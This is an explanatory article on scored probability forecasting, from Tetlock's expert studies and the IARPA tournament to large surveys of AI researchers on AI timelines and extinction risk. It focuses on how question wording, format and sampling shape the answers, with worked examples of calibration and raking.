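# Tetlock-style probability forecasting and large expert surveys on the future of AI

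## Background: why expert predictions came to be scored

Judgemental forecasting means using human judgement about the evidence, not a statistical model alone, to estimate what will happen. Governments, companies and newspapers rely on it daily because few political or technological questions have a tested formula. Since the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and a growing number of colleagues have asked people to state their forecasts as numerical probabilities, then scored them against what happened. The early questions concerned elections, wars and economic growth. Researchers now ask computer scientists, economists and others the same kind of question about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, how many people will use it and what damage it may cause.

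### What a number adds to a prediction

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that her brother will come to dinner on Sunday, because he usually comes but has a cold. Her estimate is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 (here 0.7) that measures how strongly a person expects an event. Her sister, who has heard him coughing on the phone, might say 40%. Both estimates can be reasonable because the sisters know different things.

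Insurers mostly work with counts of past cases. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million, a figure that comes from counting deaths. No such count exists for war with North Korea, so anyone who wants a probability for it has to rely on judgement.

People who make predictions usually avoid numbers and call an event "likely" or "a real possibility". Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90% depending on context, so the speaker can claim to have been right whatever happens. A forecaster whose prediction seems to have failed can also say that the event almost happened or that it will still happen. American intelligence agencies long rated events on a verbal scale from very unlikely to very likely. Tetlock told the Edge Master Class of 2015 that they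 had only recently begun to attach numbers to the words.

One outcome cannot refute a 70% forecast either, since the forecaster allowed a 30% chance of the opposite. But many forecasts can be checked together. If someone gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about 70 of them should happen. A forecaster whose stated probabilities match the frequencies in this way is well calibrated. The check is weak for small samples. With ten unrelated events, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will still see five or fewer happen about 15% of the time. With a hundred, the chance of seeing fifty or fewer is below one in ten thousand.

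People in foreign policy have long questioned how subjective probability judgements can be useful, an objection Friedman takes up in *War and Chance*. Scoring forecasts partly answers it, because anyone can check a forecaster's probabilities against what happened, even if they may have begun as private hunches.

### *Expert Political Judgment*

Tetlock's interest in scoring predictions began during the Cold War, when at 30 he was by far the youngest member of a committee discussing Soviet intentions and American policy. According to The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he heard renowned specialists there make authoritative predictions that flatly contradicted one another, and counterarguments changed none of their minds. He decided to collect predictions and wait to see whether they came true.

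Tetlock collected the predictions from 1984 to 2004 and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. His 284 participants included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and they averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialties. Many were wary of the exercise, and he had to promise them anonymity. He sets out two kinds of test for good judgement in the book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*. Correspondence tests check whether a person's beliefs match what anyone can observe. Coherence and process tests check whether those beliefs are consistent with one another and whether the person revises them when evidence comes in.

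The basic question offered three possible outcomes. Collins, in notes on *Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes, so 2, 5 and 3 meant 20%, 50% and 30%. This format probably explains why some accounts of the study give 28,000 or 29,000 predictions and others give 82,361 probability estimates. At three estimates per prediction, 82,361 estimates would make about 27,500 predictions.

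Tetlock compared the experts with three benchmarks. The least demanding was chance, which gives each of the three possible outcomes a probability of one third. The next was simple extrapolation, a mechanical rule that predicts more of the same. The most demanding was formal statistical models, which were built from more data.

On average, the experts did slightly better than chance and slightly worse than the rule of predicting more of the same, as Gardner and Tetlock report in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011). The statistical models did best. The experts were badly overconfident. When they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time, Tetlock said in an interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton). Of the events they had called impossible or nearly so, 15% happened, and more than a quarter of the events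 they had called certain did not.

Experts forecasting in their own field did only about as well as professionals from other fields forecasting the same events, although they did beat undergraduates, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*. Part of the reason is that people gave too much probability to change. Specialists, who can think of many ways for a country's government to fall, did this more than outsiders.

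#### Hedgehogs and foxes

Individual forecasters varied widely around the average. Tetlock found that style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse ones, while political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not. He called the two styles "fox" and "hedgehog", labels he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a line of ancient Greek verse in which the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs work within one tradition, explain a great deal with one idea and are quick to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes borrow from several traditions, tolerate contradiction and qualify their claims. Gardner and Tetlock note that hedgehogs said "moreover" more often than "however". The groups overlap statistically, so the labels describe tendencies rather than distinct types.

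Foxes were more accurate than chance and sometimes more accurate than the extrapolation rule, though by modest margins, and they were still far less accurate than the statistical models. Hedgehogs were less accurate than chance. They did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty, where one might have expected their knowledge to help most.

Hedgehogs and foxes also differed in how they learned. Before an event, Tetlock asked experts how likely it was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Their answers can be put into Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much the outcome should change their confidence in their view. LeCompte reports that after a wrong forecast, hedgehogs made 19% of the required change and foxes made 59%. If the rule required a drop of 30 percentage points, a typical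 hedgehog's confidence fell by about 6 points and a typical fox's by about 18. After a correct forecast, hedgehogs made 80% of the required change and foxes made 60%. Foxes therefore responded about equally to success and failure, while hedgehogs readily gained confidence from correct forecasts but found reasons to discount wrong ones.

Hedgehogs may have scored worse than foxes because they made bolder predictions, which might deserve extra credit when correct, or because they faced harder questions. Tetlock adjusted the scores for boldness, difficulty and near misses, and only implausibly generous adjustments closed the gap. But when he asked foxes to imagine detailed scenarios, they found each one so plausible that their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%.

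#### The chimpanzee

Newspapers reduced Tetlock's findings to a joke that the average expert was about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee. Tetlock and Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015) that Tetlock had used the image himself and for a while did not mind the publicity. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) still sums up the book by calling the specialists barely more predictive than the chimps. That is roughly true of the overall average. People went on to conclude that expert forecasts are worthless, and the British politician Michael Gove drew on the book when he argued, during the campaign to leave the European Union, that the country had had enough of experts.

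The data do not support that conclusion. Experts beat chance most easily on questions looking one year ahead, and their accuracy fell towards chance at three to five years. An average over all horizons, and over hedgehogs and foxes together, hides both facts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did. By their account, the book showed that experts struggled to beat outsiders, and to beat base rates (how often events of the same kind have happened before) on changes of leader, policy shifts and economic indicators. It did not show that experts were no better than chance, and it had no data on forecasts beyond five years.

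The design of the questions also helped the dart-throwing chimpanzee, Tetlock's image for random guessing. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, observes that the questions were hard and the answer options few. Someone who understood the subject had already narrowed the possible outcomes to three sensible ones. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2005, admired the book but objected that its sample suffered from severe selection. His objection has some merit, because a test that leaves out the many questions on which specialists agree and are right will make them look worse than they are. Such a test can still compare forecasters with one another on the questions it does ask, so the objection weakens the finding about foxes and hedgehogs less than it weakens the comparison with random guessing.

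### The ACE tournament

*Expert Political Judgment* recorded how well people forecast when they worked alone and anonymously, with no public winners or losers. It did not test how well they could forecast if they were trying to win, which the American intelligence community had reason to care about. The book had caught the attention of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. In 2011, a National Academy of Sciences report urged the agencies to systematically track the accuracy of their analysts' probability forecasts. IARPA launched its forecasting tournament in response, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015).

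The programme was called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. According to IARPA's description, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, it aimed to make intelligence forecasts more accurate, precise and timely by finding better ways to elicit, weight and combine many people's judgements. Five university-based teams competed. Each could recruit, train and experiment as it liked, but all had to answer the same questions and submit forecasts by 9 a.m. Eastern time every day from September 2011 to June 2015.

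IARPA posed nearly 500 questions, such as whether a country would withdraw from the eurozone, whether the Nikkei share index would close above 9,500, and whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Most concerned events more than a month but less than a year away, a much shorter horizon than in Tetlock's earlier work. IARPA also picked questions on which a reasonable answer lay somewhere between 10% and 90%, as AI Impacts explains in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019). The tournament therefore provides little evidence about forecasting very rare events, and its lessons may not apply to catastrophes.

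Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team, the Good Judgment Project, which drew more than 20,000 volunteers over the four years and won easily. Tetlock and Gardner report that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, on a score that penalises the squared gap between probability and outcome, and beat the other university teams by 30% to 70%. IARPA dropped those teams after two years. Tetlock and Gardner also report that the project outperformed professional analysts with access to classified information. AI Impacts describes this as a comparison with a prediction market in which the analysts traded; they were not among the five competing teams.

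The project also gave the field its best-known term, "superforecasters". At the end of each year, it gave this name to the most accurate 2% of its forecasters and grouped them into elite teams. In the second year, there were 60 superforecasters in five teams of twelve.

Among thousands of entrants, some will top the table by luck, and their scores should fall back towards the average the following year. Several experts whom the project consulted expected this, but *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) reports that it did not happen, two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. This is good evidence that the selection picked up more than luck. It does not isolate the effect of talent, because those selected also received a flattering title and able teammates. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues concede that they did not know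 how ordinary forecasters would have done with the same treatment.

The term "superforecaster" now also covers people who later did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, although most superforecasters still come from ACE. AI now competes with them at the top of the field. The Hindustan Times (2026) reported that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, in September 2026.

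### From world politics to AI

People collect forecasts either to predict the future or to learn what a group believes. IARPA wanted accurate predictions, so the Good Judgment Project was free to favour its best forecasters and set the rest aside. A pollster surveying AI researchers can't do that, because the purpose is to find out what the researchers think, whether or not they are right. If most of them expect some advance in 2040 and it arrives in 2026, the poll has failed as a prediction but may still have measured their beliefs accurately. That measurement is useful because governments consult these researchers anyway and act on what they hear.

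The early polls of AI researchers were of this second kind. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), Müller and Bostrom in 2014 mainly gauged the range of opinion, and Grace and colleagues in 2018 moved towards asking about milestones that later events could settle. Tetlock then co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which applied the tournaments' methods to AI. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, including AI. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, serves both purposes. About once a month, it surveys experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, along with superforecasters and members of the public, and it ties rewards to accuracy.

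## Writing questions that can be settled, and how wording changes the answers

LEAP can reward accurate forecasters only if someone can later check who was accurate. A claim such as "AI will transform mathematics" is too vague to check, as is a forecast that something "might happen". Organisers therefore write questions that an outcome can settle, using criteria they set in advance. Forecasters call settling a question "resolution".

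### From a vague claim to a question

Murphy and colleagues give the full text of a 2025 LEAP question that covers part of the claim about mathematics. To write it, FRI had to replace each vague word with something people could check.

FRI replaced "transform" with a specific achievement, solving a Millennium Prize Problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of the hardest open problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for each solution. By July 2025, around the time FRI wrote the question, mathematicians had solved only one.

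The question also had to define what counts as AI involvement, because mathematicians use software constantly. A program that finds a proof by itself should count, unlike a spell checker, but many cases will fall in between. FRI counted substantial assistance as well as outright solutions. For assistance to be substantial, a majority of five mathematicians who specialise in the field must agree that the AI's part was original and important and that people probably could not have produced it without the AI.

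FRI then asked for a separate probability for each of three dates, the ends of 2027, 2030 and 2040. It named the Clay institute as the source for whether a solution exists, and it made No the default answer if there is no credible report of one.

The default affects what people are forecasting. Suppose an AI produces a correct proof in November 2027 and the institute is still checking it on New Year's Eve. Under a literal reading of the criteria, the answer for 2027 is No, and a forecaster who foresaw the proof loses points because the checking was slow. Good criteria reduce disputes but rarely eliminate them, and the test for substantial assistance still leaves room for argument because nobody can observe whether mathematicians would have found the proof without the AI.

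Questions that depend on someone else's data need more fallback rules. Another LEAP question is about the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. If Epoch AI stops reporting scores, perhaps because models get more than 90% right, FRI will settle the question with at least three outside experts. If Epoch AI changes the problems, FRI will pay for a test on the original set. If a model has been trained on the answers, FRI may adjust or throw out its score.

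### Question formats

LEAP mostly uses three formats, each with its own scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event, respondents give a probability. For a quantity, they usually give three quantiles. A forecaster who answers 40%, 55% and 70% for the best FrontierMath score on some date thinks there is a one-in-four chance the score will be below 40%, an even chance it will be below 55%, and a one-in-four chance it will be above 70%. The distance from 40 to 70 shows how unsure she is. For some questions, LEAP asks for a point estimate, a single best guess that doesn't show this uncertainty. An example is the percentage of its expert panel that will agree at the end of 2030 that hallucination is still a serious limitation of AI.

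A survey about timing can fix the year and ask for a probability, or fix the probability and ask for a year. Suppose a researcher gives some milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 60 years. Asked in the fixed-year format how likely the milestone is within 20 years, she answers 50%. Asked in the fixed-probability format when the chance reaches 50%, she answers 20 years. Both answers express the same belief, so anyone with settled beliefs should give matching answers in the two formats.

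### What can be settled and what matters

A question can be easy to settle and still miss what people care about. To track investment in AI, FRI used a public series from the website Our World in Data. The series covers private investment and probably leaves out spending by listed companies and governments, companies' internal research, and data centres. Forecasters could predict it perfectly and still know little about how much money is going into AI.

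Data sources also change after people have answered. LEAP respondents forecast the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI, and FRI showed them a starting value of 2% from a study based on workers' own reports. A later version of the study gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A respondent who expected AI use to double from 2% would have answered 4%, which is about the starting value in the revised study.

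FRI also asked how large AI's effect on society will be by the end of 2040, which is probably closer to what a government minister wants to know. It used a scale from the writer Nate Silver, on which level 5 is an effect comparable to that of a leading brand of windscreen wiper and level 10 to that of the rise of humans. FRI told respondents it would never resolve the question, because the answer is inherently subjective, and offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead. As a compromise, the panel's own opinion in 2030 will settle some broad questions. One of these, on the pace of AI progress, drew a complaint about its wording.

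Even a question with a number, a date and a list of sources can be ambiguous. In its third survey, LEAP asked what percentage of weekly lesson time American schoolchildren would spend, on average, using AI tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy and colleagues dropped the question from their analysis because forecasters had read it in opposing ways.

The background material may have contributed to the confusion between hours and pupils. There was no official figure for hours, so FRI supplied figures for pupils, including a survey in which 75% of pupils worldwide said they had used AI. If half of all pupils used an AI tool for one hour in a 28-hour week, the correct answer would be under 2%, but someone thinking about pupils might write 50%. The average of those two answers would not match what either person expected.

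### Müller and Bostrom's poll

The best-known surveys of AI researchers asked about a much more distant milestone, roughly the point at which machines can do whatever people can. Nobody could check the answers soon, and small differences in definition changed the answers a great deal.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, human-like abilities), members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited AI authors. Of those invited, 170 (31%) replied.

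Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level intelligence" because they thought it would provoke resistance. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Using the fixed-probability format, they found median answers of 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

They later had doubts about the word "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in. A few common jobs employ many people, so a machine could reach one threshold long before the other.

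Critics also questioned the sample. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from the conferences on general intelligence, whose participants might be inclined to expect it early. The results fit his suspicion, though the difference is modest. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among the conference participants and 2050 among the most cited authors.

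The choice of threshold can move the date further than that. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent saw an even chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid for, and that within 50 years it could do 99% of them. The gap is reasonable, because a machine that does 90% of paid tasks still leaves plenty of work for people, but a headline about "human-level AI" could use either date.

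### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of this kind, asking nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, in which 352 researchers responded, 21% of those contacted. All had published at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the two later rounds. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the recent authors at the same two conferences and got 738 responses, a rate of 17%. In 2023, it added four publication venues and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. In the 2023 invitations, AI Impacts described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views, and offered $50 after a trial showed that payment increased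 replies.

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents different question wordings. The groups should hold much the same beliefs on average, so a large difference in their answers must come from the wording.

One group of respondents forecast the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts kept Müller and Bostrom's term but gave it a far more demanding definition, the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another group forecast "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Under both definitions, respondents were to judge what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

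Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the years when the average reached 10% and 50%. The dates below reflect what researchers believed at the time and are not current forecasts.

| Milestone and probability | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
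| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

#### Tasks and occupations

The 50% date for occupations is 77 years later than the one for tasks in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in 2022 and 69 years later in 2023. This is odd, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

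Single occupations show the same pattern. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to outperform people at every task before machines could replace surgeons or AI researchers. The gap therefore can't come only from the difficulty of imagining the last job to be automated.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains little, since it could delay the date by seven decades only if respondents thought a major disruption was very likely.

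The order of the questions seems a more promising explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. Tetlock's foxes found events likelier when they imagined them in detail, but imagining obstacles may have made full automation seem less likely to these respondents.

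Respondents may also have understood the terms differently from how the survey defined them. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told not to. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, considers whether respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job. Someone who expected this could, without contradiction, give 2047 for tasks and a date in the next century for jobs.

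#### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also split respondents at random between the two timing formats. In the fixed-probability format, people gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. In the fixed-year format, they gave probabilities for set numbers of years ahead, usually 10, 20 and 50. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probability group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the fixed-year group put it 34 years away. The fixed-year format had also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

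Some answers were logically impossible regardless of the question format. In 2023, about 200 people gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved later, but a milestone can't be less likely to arrive by 2043 than by 2033. Grace and colleagues removed those answers.

#### The change from 2022 to 2023

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year.

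Switching the question format moves the date by 17 years, which is more than the 13-year change between surveys. But AI Impacts used the same wordings in the same proportions both times, so the effects of format should largely cancel out. Grace and colleagues also checked the change within the fixed-probability group alone and found it statistically significant. The four new venues did not explain the change either, since authors from the original two conferences gave almost the same date for high-level machine intelligence as the others.

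*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" by 2060. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed some people from the 2016 survey, whose combined date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076. Comparing those two dates could mislead, because the group was so small that the 14-year change was not statistically significant.

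### Extinction in percentages and odds

In 2023, AI Impacts tried three wordings of a question about human extinction, each with a different group. The first group gave the probability that advances in AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The second group's question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control AI, and the third group's question set a limit of 100 years. The median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%.

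The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% was 47% for the general wording, 51% for loss of control and 41% with the time limit. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI in general. But the four-point difference could easily be chance, and overall the wording made little difference.

FRI found a far larger effect in a 2023 experiment that asked college graduates about existential risk from AI. Grace and colleagues describe it as an extreme example of a framing effect. People gave much lower estimates when FRI showed them the odds of various rare events as examples. Answers to different versions of the question differed by a factor of almost a million, which is about the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

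Many of these people probably thought extinction very unlikely and had to turn "very unlikely" into a number, rather than holding a firm view that the examples changed. As a percentage, 1% looks tiny, and few people would think to write the 1 in 8 million flood risk as 0.0000125% without help. Odds make such numbers easy to express, and the examples show roughly how likely rare events are. The examples may also pull answers down too far, because a list of floods and lightning strikes suggests that extinction by AI is the same sort of event.

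AI researchers may be less susceptible, since they work with numbers and know the subject. If practice with small probabilities lowered estimates, researchers who had thought more about AI risk would probably give lower figures. In the 2023 survey they gave higher ones, with a median of 9% against 5% for those who had thought about it little. This is weak evidence, because worry about AI may have led them to think about the risk.

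### Confused beliefs or different questions

Wording can change answers for different reasons. In the LEAP question on school hours, people answered different questions without knowing it. When asked about 90% of tasks and about 99% of tasks, they knew the questions were different and answered them differently. Neither result suggests that their beliefs were confused.

The two timing formats are better evidence of confusion, because they are two ways of asking the same question. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. The rest had to work out much of their answer during a survey that took about 16 minutes, and people doing that are likely to be influenced by the numbers they are shown. Part of the gap may come from the analysis, though, because the fixed-probability group stated its 50% year directly,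 while Grace and colleagues had to estimate the fixed-year group's from a fitted curve.

The 69-year gap between tasks and occupations probably has more than one cause. The definitions as written leave little room for a gap that large, but readers do not always take them as written. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review from the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers. It describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the survey had told respondents to ignore, and a busy respondent could easily make the same mistake. The review concludes that differences in definition explain some of the disagreement about dates but not all, since people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

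AI Impacts could learn more by asking each person both questions, pointing out any conflict between the answers, and asking which one they would change. People who had adoption in mind would explain the difference and keep both dates, while those who had been guessing would revise one. Without such a test, anyone who cites 2047 as the date AI researchers expected in 2023 should also cite 2116.

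## Choosing whom to ask and adjusting for who replies

The dates of 2047 and 2116 come from the 15% of researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and nobody knows what the other 85% would have said. If researchers who expect powerful AI soon were more likely to respond, the dates are earlier than the field as a whole expected, no matter how well the questions were worded.

The target population is the group whose views pollsters want to know, which for AI Impacts was AI researchers. The sampling frame is the list from which pollsters invite people, in this case researchers who had recently published at six venues. A company researcher who publishes nothing belongs to the population but isn't in the frame. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when the people who reply would give different answers from those who don't. A low response rate doesn't automatically cause it. If the 15%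 who replied had been a random draw, 2,778 answers would have been plenty.

The people who reply to AI surveys probably aren't a random sample of those asked. Murphy and colleagues point out that in Müller and Bostrom's poll, people working on the theory of AI were more likely both to reply and to worry about AI's effects. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, those who replied had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations, and such researchers were more optimistic about when human-level AI would arrive.

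### Who counts as an AI expert

AI experts have no formal licence, so the organisers of each survey decide who counts as one. A researcher who publishes at machine-learning conferences knows how models are trained. An engineer at a leading company may have used models that the public hasn't seen. An economist knows how long earlier technologies took to raise productivity, and a policy researcher knows which laws might slow AI down. The machine-learning researcher and the engineer are better placed to forecast AI's scores on mathematics tests, while the economist is probably better placed to forecast the share of working hours in which people use AI.

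*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a study of 272 experts who had at least two years' work on AI risk or at least three substantial publications. Only nine worked for a company building the most advanced models. People who have spent two years on AI risk presumably think the subject deserves the time, so the entry requirement may favour people who consider the risks serious.

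In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of experts in an earlier Pew Research Center survey. Some of this gap may come from the surveys' dates or wording rather than the choice of experts, because the public was also less favourable in the later survey, at 10% compared with Pew's 17%. In both surveys, the experts or practitioners were a little over three times as likely as the public to be favourable.

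### How LEAP found its experts

FRI divided LEAP's experts into computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and compiled a separate list for each group.

For computer scientists, FRI took the 200 most cited authors in a database of AI papers, then added 100 highly cited people earlier in their careers so that older researchers wouldn't crowd them out. It also invited lead authors of the papers that reviewers had rated highest at two leading conferences. The economists were mostly highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth, along with 60 members of a standing panel of prominent American economists. The industry list combined contributors to leading language models with technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million. For policy, FRI picked up to five researchers at random from each of 62 think tanks or AI programmes within them. It also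 invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom took part.

FRI wanted to list 550 people from the heavily funded companies but could identify only 370, because its source had no contact details for ten of the thirty companies. The database search for AI papers also returned papers on topics such as solar radiation forecasting and earthquake early warning, whose authors may know no more than other scientists about where language models are heading.

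The original lists held 1,773 names. Too few people replied, so FRI expanded the lists to 4,013. It also let invitees recommend others, which led to 172 more invitations. Recommendations can fill a panel with like-minded people, so FRI asked each recommender for two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. Recommended people had to meet the criteria for another list or have enough academic citations, usually more than 1,000. This rule excluded only seven of those who enrolled.

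Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Elsewhere they give a total of 280 participants and don't explain the difference.

| Group | Names on the widened list | Participants, lower count | Participants, higher count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 76 |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 68 |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 76 |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 119 |
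| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 339 |

These figures give a response rate of roughly 7% or 8%, since it is unclear which of them include the recommended people. Either way, industry staff were the least likely to take part, at under 5%, and policy researchers the most likely, at over 10%. Both overall rates are below the 15% that AI Impacts achieved, but AI Impacts asked people to complete one short survey, while LEAP asks them to complete about twelve a year.

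Superforecasters were far easier to recruit. FRI invited 67 through the company that keeps the list of them, and 60 took part. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the American public, mostly people who had worked hard on FRI's earlier projects. Few of the first replies came from older Republicans or people without a degree, so FRI recruited more of both groups.

### Pay, effort and dropping out

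Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. Prizes for accuracy and for good explanations are additional.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The true times may be longer, because the timer stops when someone leaves the page to look something up. Based on the recorded times, a typical expert earned about $227 an hour and a typical superforecaster about $56. Despite the lower hourly pay, nearly half of the superforecasters' explanations were over 100 words long, compared with a quarter of the experts'.

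Payment can increase replies without making them more representative. A fee of $167 probably means more to a doctoral student than to a senior engineer at OpenAI. LEAP's respondents were younger on average than the people on the original lists (37 versus 40), though pay is only one possible reason.

Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell 23% between the first and second surveys and 4% between the second and third. The 23% is hard to reconcile with the other counts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered the second survey. If only 339 answered at least one of the three, the first drop can't have been more than about 18%. The higher figure may include the public, or people whom FRI later removed for low effort.

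Dropouts do more harm to a panel than to a one-off poll, because their departure may change the average from one survey to the next. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, FRI did not repeat a question from its first survey until its eighth. If the doubters had dropped out by then, the panel's average would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

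### Raking

When a survey has too many replies from one kind of person, researchers usually give each of those replies less weight. Raking does this for several traits at once. It requires only the overall share of each trait in the target group, and it repeatedly adjusts the weights, one trait at a time, until all the weighted shares match the target group's.

Suppose a pollster invites equal numbers of company and university researchers, half of them under 40. A hundred people reply, but only 20 work for companies and only 30 are under 40, including 10 of the company researchers. She first weights each company reply by 2.5 and each university reply by 0.625, so that each group counts for 50. The under-40s now count for 37.5, so she multiplies their weights by about 1.33 and everyone else's by 0.8.

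| Respondents | Replies | After matching employer | After matching age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, under 40 | 10 | 25 | 33.3 |
| Company, 40 or over | 10 | 25 | 20 |
| University, under 40 | 20 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| University, 40 or over | 60 | 37.5 | 30 |

Matching age has pushed the company share up to 53.3%, so she adjusts for employer again, then for age, and the corrections soon become too small to matter. Suppose the company researchers give some event a 60% chance on average and the university researchers give it 30%. The plain average of the replies is 36%, and the weighted average is 45%. If both groups had said 40%, the weights would have changed nothing. But each young company researcher now counts for more than three people, so one careless answer from that group can noticeably shift the result.

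#### LEAP's adjustments

FRI raked its experts' answers on age, experience, gender, education, continent and two affiliations that might influence their views of AI. These were employment at a top AI lab and ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with directing resources towards improving the world. FRI defined ties to the movement broadly, counting anyone whose work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risks. It also gave each of the four expert groups a quarter of the total weight.

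| | Target, from the original lists | Respondents | Respondents after raking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Staff of top AI labs | 18% | 8% | 16% |

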